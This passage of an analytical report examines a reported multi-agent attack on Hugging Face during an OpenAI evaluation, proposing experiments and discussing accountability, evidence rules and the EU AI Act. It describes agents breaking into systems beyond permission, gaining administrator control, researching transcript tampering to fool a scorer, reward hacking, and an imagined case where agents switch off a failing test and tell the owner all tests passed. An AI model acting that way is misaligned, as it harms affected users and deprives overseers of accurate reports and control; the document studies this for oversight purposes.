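The finding about three agents is much stronger statistically, but it isn't evidence of a complicated group mind. In the groups whose agents thought about others, data from three agents predicted the next error no better than data from the best two. Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning in pairs with the group's overall result.

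The groups thinking about others didn't clearly play better, since success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both tended to do better (p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that a group needs agents with different roles and a common direction.

He repeated the game with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. So the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1. But all these models are much older than those in the Hugging Face attack, and he tested only one game.

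#### What the game adds

The agents in each group ran on the same model and couldn't send messages, yet an instruction to think about others changed how their guesses fitted together. One agent chose 8 partly to cover the lower numbers in case someone else picked 9 or 10. Its reason was individual but concerned the rest of the group. Blocking messages may leave some coordination in place if agents know about each other and receive a common signal. An experiment on the Hugging Face agents would have to remove such signals as well as block messages.

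The game can't show what the instruction would do without the biographies, because no group received it alone. It also can't show how much direct communication would have added.

#### Later work

Riedl and Rosas present the same experiment again as an example of a general method, so their paper isn't an independent replication. They stress that the result depends on what a researcher counts as a part, which outcome she chooses and how far ahead she looks. They also distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its cause.

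Applying the method to the Hugging Face log would be difficult. The 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, and the agents wrote text and code, not numbers. A model would first have to sort their actions into categories, and its mistakes would affect the scores.

Interventions can give better evidence about causes. Riedl and Rosas describe research in which disabling the more synergistic components inside a language model harmed its performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. The equivalent for a group of agents would be to remove a coordinator in some runs and an ordinary agent in others. *TerraLingua* included a simpler intervention, a condition that stopped agents from reading notes. The low rates of collective memory and division of labour in that condition fit the interaction explanation, though the rates rely on a model's labels and the agents could still send messages.

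### The experiment that would decide

Researchers could give the agents the original tasks again, in a sealed environment with a replica of Hugging Face's servers. They would assign agents at random to one of four arrangements:

- **Working board:** Agents can read and write messages, as in July.
- **No board:** Agents can't communicate or notice each other's activity.
- **Recorded board:** Agents can read messages from an earlier run, but no other agent reads what they write.
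- **Interrupted board:** The board works, but the researchers stop the main coordinator partway through. In matching runs, they stop an equally active agent that isn't coordinating anything.

They would run each arrangement with copies of one model and with a mixture of models. They would repeat each version many times, because the result of a single run might depend on one lucky discovery.

In July, about 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. If about 58% also attacked the replica without a board, interaction would explain little about how many took part. The mixed groups would then help determine whether the agents attacked because of shared training or for separate reasons. If only 5% attacked without a board, the messages would explain most of the participation. The recorded board would show whether agents needed only the information in the messages or also needed to reply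 to each other and divide up work. If projects recovered after losing their coordinator, the way the agents were organised would explain more than the coordinator's particular decisions.

The investigators couldn't run anything like this because they couldn't query HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Sol was available, but an experiment on Sol would show how Sol behaves, and Sol made up only about 5% of the agents.

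Existing records might still provide a partial answer. OpenAI chose the main set of transcripts to cover agents that used the board. Transcripts of agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board would show how many looked for a way into Hugging Face on their own. This comparison would be weaker evidence than random assignment, because the agents that found the board were often already searching for ways to cheat. Investigators could also compare the 122 Sol transcripts in the main set with the 1,074 from HPIM. If Sol agents had more trouble with the cryptic messages, that would support the idea that HPIM agents understood each other because they were copies.

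## What machine summaries mean for accountability

If that experiment showed that few agents attack without a board, "the swarm did it" would be a fair short explanation of what caused the July attack. But Hugging Face also needs to know who should answer for the damage, and the sentence is almost no help with that. A swarm has no money, a court can't question it, and OpenAI has since deactivated the model that most of this swarm ran on.

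### Many hands

In a 1980 essay on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson asked what each official had done and could have foreseen, and rejected the common responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group. He thought that if everyone is equally responsible, citizens have nobody in particular to call to account.

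Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s, after mistakes by several people and organisations. She also described the habit of blaming the computer, which is tempting because the computer acted between the human mistake and the harm. Saying "the swarm did it" combines the two problems, because it blames the software for a harm to which many people may have contributed.

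Many people made decisions that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face:

- ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included tasks that no agent could solve in the permitted way.
- OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for Artifactory. In May, agents used these to build a message board without exploiting any flaw.
- OpenAI switched off certain safeguards for the evaluation, to measure what the models could do without them.
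- OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward.
- OpenAI staff noticed agents using a message board in May and again on 27 June, when those on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
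- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and made several repairs, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations two days later.
- Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in a public dataset.

The agents' transcripts contain traces of these decisions, such as the task instructions, but not the discussions behind them. A summary can therefore describe the log accurately and still leave out every person who might be to blame. Describing single agents instead of the group doesn't help, because a sentence about how agent 38148c found the credentials also names nobody Hugging Face could sue. To find the people, an investigator needs other records, such as staff messages, alerts and approvals. The agreement that let Wijk and colleagues study the agents so closely excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

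### When the fault belongs to the organisation

Looking for each person's share of responsibility can also miss faults in the organization as a whole. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no reliable way of knowing that they were open. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. But a prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because English law at the time allowed a company to be convicted only if a senior individual was also guilty.

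Pettit worries that each person in such a case may have done too little wrong to account for the whole disaster. If the law can't blame the company, some of the responsibility falls on no one. He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and can act on that judgement. Companies can meet these conditions through their procedures. Blaming the company doesn't excuse its members, who can still be held responsible for what they did in its name.

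OpenAI describes a similar failure. Despite the sightings in May and June, it writes, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still weren't aware in early July of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Punishing whoever was on call on 27 June might be partly fair, but it would leave the reporting system unchanged. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) therefore calls for the government to examine systemic failures. However, this account of the failure comes from OpenAI itself, and blaming the system can also protect executives who could have changed it, so Thompson's question about what each of them knew still needs an answer.

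Pettit's argument supports holding OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't extend easily to the board. A company persists, owns property, and has officers who can explain its decisions and change its procedures. The board had some conventions and a few prominent coordinators. "OpenAI failed to connect the warnings" and "the board attacked Hugging Face" both describe a group as acting, but a court can give orders only to OpenAI.

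### Different people to blame for the same summary

Whether a summary names "the team" or "agent A" doesn't settle who should answer for a harm, as an imaginary case shows. Suppose the online shop's customers lose money after the agents switch off the refund test. The facts about the people involved can vary while the log and its summary stay the same, recording that the team voted two to one to switch off the test and that the owner was not told.

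| What people did | Who seems most to blame |
|---|---|
| The owner wrote the two-vote rule and ignored a warning that the agents switched off tests | The owner |
| The model's developer promised that its agents never switch off tests, knowing this was false | The developer |
| A contractor let the agents change tests, against the owner's orders | The contractor |

The summary is true in all three versions, so it can't be used to decide between them. Rewriting it with A as the subject wouldn't change any of the answers.

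In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case about a single chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada denied liability, and the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline would have had the same duty to its customer if ten agents had voted on the answer.

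The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is also against the company. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

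A collective description can still affect how much blame a particular decision deserves. If most of the agents attacked only because of what they read on the board, keeping them apart would have prevented most of the attack, so the shared credentials and the missed warnings are more serious failures. If they would have attacked separately anyway, the impossible tasks and the training matter more. A court might also need to know whether anyone could have foreseen that isolated agents would organise.

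Intent is easier to get wrong. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that autonomous systems are a problem for criminal laws that depend on proving human intent. An aim that spread among agents isn't necessarily an aim of anyone at OpenAI, even though the sentence "The board wanted to break into Hugging Face" seems to supply the missing intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for cases where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, described the general idea as "if you break it, you pay for it".

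Under such a rule, a court could largely ignore the agents' goals. It would still need to know whose agents caused the damage, and perhaps how to divide liability among several companies. Records of individual agents would help with that, particularly if agents from different companies had shared a board.

### An analyst from the same family

A summary used to assign blame is evidence, so readers would normally ask whether its author had a reason to slant it. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. This potential conflict of interest should be disclosed, and Wijk and colleagues do so. They also write that they can't rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them. Sol agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew to be unwanted, and reading about this could have made collusion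 more salient to the analysis agents.

The comparison with an accountant is imperfect because the analysis agents were separate runs with a different task and had no job or reputation to protect. The problem the investigators observed was also less sinister. Wijk said the main trouble with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. But an analyst that accepts an agent's excuses can distort a summary as much as a dishonest one.

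Having the same model read a log a second time gives limited protection against omissions. Suppose a log contains 100 passages in which an agent deceives someone, and the first reader misses 20. A second reader that independently misses a fifth of such passages would miss only 4 of those 20, but another copy of the first reader might miss 16. A model from another company should miss fewer of the same passages, though it may still share some errors because companies train on similar text.

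Cross-examination is also harder. A lawyer can ask a human analyst why she ignored a message and compare her answer with her notes. Questioning Sol later starts a new run, which has no record of the first unless somebody provides the transcript. Even with the transcript, its explanation may be an after-the-fact guess. Investigators should therefore keep the analysis agents' own transcripts as evidence.

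### Control over the record

OpenAI controlled most of what the investigators could see and publish. It chose the dates in scope, limited raw quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It also commented on the drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed their "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. They stand by their conclusions and state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

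The records came from OpenAI too, and the investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. Agents could probably have edited or deleted old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did this, partly because they had little reason to, but the investigators didn't have the transcripts from that period to check.

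METR had published its own idea of a proper investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder describes the access it called for, most of which the investigators didn't get:

| What METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps |
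| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Critics have focused on these gaps. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which employs one of the three investigators, told the New York Times that the investigators covered only a small part of what happened. He thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Representative Greg Casar, whose letter to OpenAI appears in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), said six days of supervised access for "hand-picked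 investigators" was no substitute for public release.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and can work with groups like METR. They say no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

The same observation supports the case for early voluntary cooperation. Without OpenAI's consent, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account in August. The transcripts it added for the later visits also changed the investigators' understanding of the attack. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This seems a good reason to accept imperfect access during an emergency, but a weaker one for letting companies keep setting the terms, because even an honest investigator has an incentive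 to be gentle if she depends on the next invitation.

Later arrangements only partly remove that incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and already has a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

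### How the account changes in use

By September, members of Congress were using the investigators' account as evidence, and their retellings had begun to differ from it. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the broader effort. He cited the investigators' section on trip-wires, but those were experiments to get information about the scorer. He also wrote that the agents coordinated to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues did find extensive research on tampering with transcripts, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not humans. That difference matters to anyone deciding how dangerous the agents are or what laws to pass.

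In his letter, Hawley cited the assessment and wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. But the assessment didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes. The 27 June entry in OpenAI's own report is better evidence, but it doesn't show who in the company knew what.

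In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told the same senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". Links to the records would help, but only if readers can open them. Blumenthal's readers could follow his footnote to the report but not to the transcripts.

### US rules of evidence

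In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 already allows a party to prove the content of voluminous records with a summary, chart or calculation if the records can't be conveniently examined in court. The records must be admissible, and the party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order the party to bring them to court. A December 2024 amendment clarified that the summary is itself evidence, whether or not the records are also in evidence. Judges can still exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative.

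The rule suits an accountant's total of ten years of invoices, because the other side can redo the sum. "About 700 agents joined the attack" is fairly similar if the party discloses how it decided what counted as joining. "The board wanted to understand the scorer" fits the rule less well, because it interprets the records as well as reporting their content, and the other side could reasonably call it argument.

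The duty to share the originals would be an obstacle to using a summary like the investigators', because they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Someone suing OpenAI would first have to obtain the transcripts through the court and would then need a similar analysis. The investigators' analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, so a right to inspect the originals would be of little use to someone who couldn't afford to analyse them.

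Rule 107, also in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram or animation that helps a jury follow the evidence. An aid isn't evidence, and it normally can't go into the jury room. A judge who thought a narrative of the attack too argumentative for Rule 1006 might still let a lawyer show it as an aid. But jurors may remember an animation better than the evidence, especially if it shows a swarm moving as a single body.

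Neither rule was written for machine-generated summaries. At present, National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains, a party usually has to show only that machine-generated evidence is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would partly fill this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to pass Rule 702's tests for experts if the same evidence from a witness would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists four tests: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. For a classifier sweep, the party would have to show how much of the log the model read and how often it was wrong on similar logs.

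The proposal has stalled. The committee that drafts evidence rules published it for comment in August 2025. The only dissenting vote came from the Justice Department, which thinks the existing rules are enough. In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the proposal, and in June the committee above it sent it back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Critics feared it would cover routine material such as location data, or force poorer parties to hire costly experts.

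Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth would replace "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording would suit agent logs well because transcripts and ordinary records of what a computer did are also machine-generated, and it singles out the conclusions drawn from them. Those conclusions, such as an analysis agent's statement that 700 agents joined an attack, are what need testing.

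A party can avoid the question by having a human expert present the analysis, since Rule 702 then applies directly. Experts may rely on material that others in their field would reasonably rely on. A judge would have to decide whether that includes a thousand pages that analysis agents wrote and the expert has only partly read.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European rules mainly cover record-keeping and incident reporting, so they apply at an earlier stage than the American ones. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner if someone dies or critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider must also investigate, but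 it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The reporting rule is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies to few systems until these officially count as high-risk.

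Providers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It isn't clear how far the duty would have covered the attack. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, which may well apply to OpenAI's internal model, but Sol was already public. A break-in also counts as a serious incident under the Act only if it causes certain kinds of harm.

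The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in January 2026, and that the company didn't discover this until August. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before discovering the access.

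The Act requires logs but sets no standard for the summaries people will read instead. An authority that receives a report on a multi-agent incident will probably get a summary written by the company under investigation with the help of its own models.

### Requirements for an accountable summary

These cases suggest that a summary used to assign blame should link each important claim, including claims about a group, to records. For example, "The board approved the change" should link to the messages of approval, any objections, and whatever rule made the approval count. The summary also needs records of human decisions, because an agent log alone will usually lead back only to agents.

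The summary should come with the prompts, the taxonomy, the model names and the analysis agents' transcripts. A reader who knows that the prompt asked for "group behaviour" will interpret the summary's description of a group differently. A prompt for reading logs is usually less sensitive than the logs, which weakens any objection from companies that sharing it would reveal trade secrets.

Error estimates have to cover what the model missed as well as what it flagged. Suppose a model leaves a million passages unflagged, and a checker reads 300 of them at random and finds no deception. She can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged passages contain deception, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 missed cases. Anyone who reports "We found no deception" should therefore also give the sample size.

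When competent readers disagree, the summary should include the other reading and the evidence for it. The two reports on Hugging Face put different motives first, and a judge who had only one report might not learn that most of the agents seemed to have both motives.

A named person should sign the summary and take responsibility for it. She need not have read the whole log, but she should state which claims she checked herself. Without that statement, her signature could be worse than none, because readers could mistake a machine's guess for a human expert's judgment.

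People blamed in a summary and people harmed by the incident should both be able to test the summary. The first group might include OpenAI staff who were on call in June, who may have a reasonable explanation that isn't in the log. The second includes Hugging Face. Publishing the full logs would often be unwise, because they can contain passwords, private data and working attacks. Courts already handle such material by restricting who may see it, and an investigating body could do the same. It could also pay for the computing power that a poorer party needs to run its own analysis.

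For the shop's ten-line log, a summary that met these requirements could still be short:

> A proposed switching off the failing refund test (line 4). B reasoned that the test was out of date and approved (lines 5–6). C objected that customers were getting the wrong refunds (lines 7–8). The change took effect because the instructions required only two approvals (lines 1 and 9). A then told the owner that all tests passed, which was misleading (line 10). I don't yet know who wrote the approval rule or whether anyone had warned the owner about it. A language model drafted this summary. I checked every sentence against the log and attached the prompt. My colleague believes A meant to deceive the owner, but I think lines 3 and 10 leave this open. The owner and the affected customers may inspect the log. Maria Lenz, investigator.
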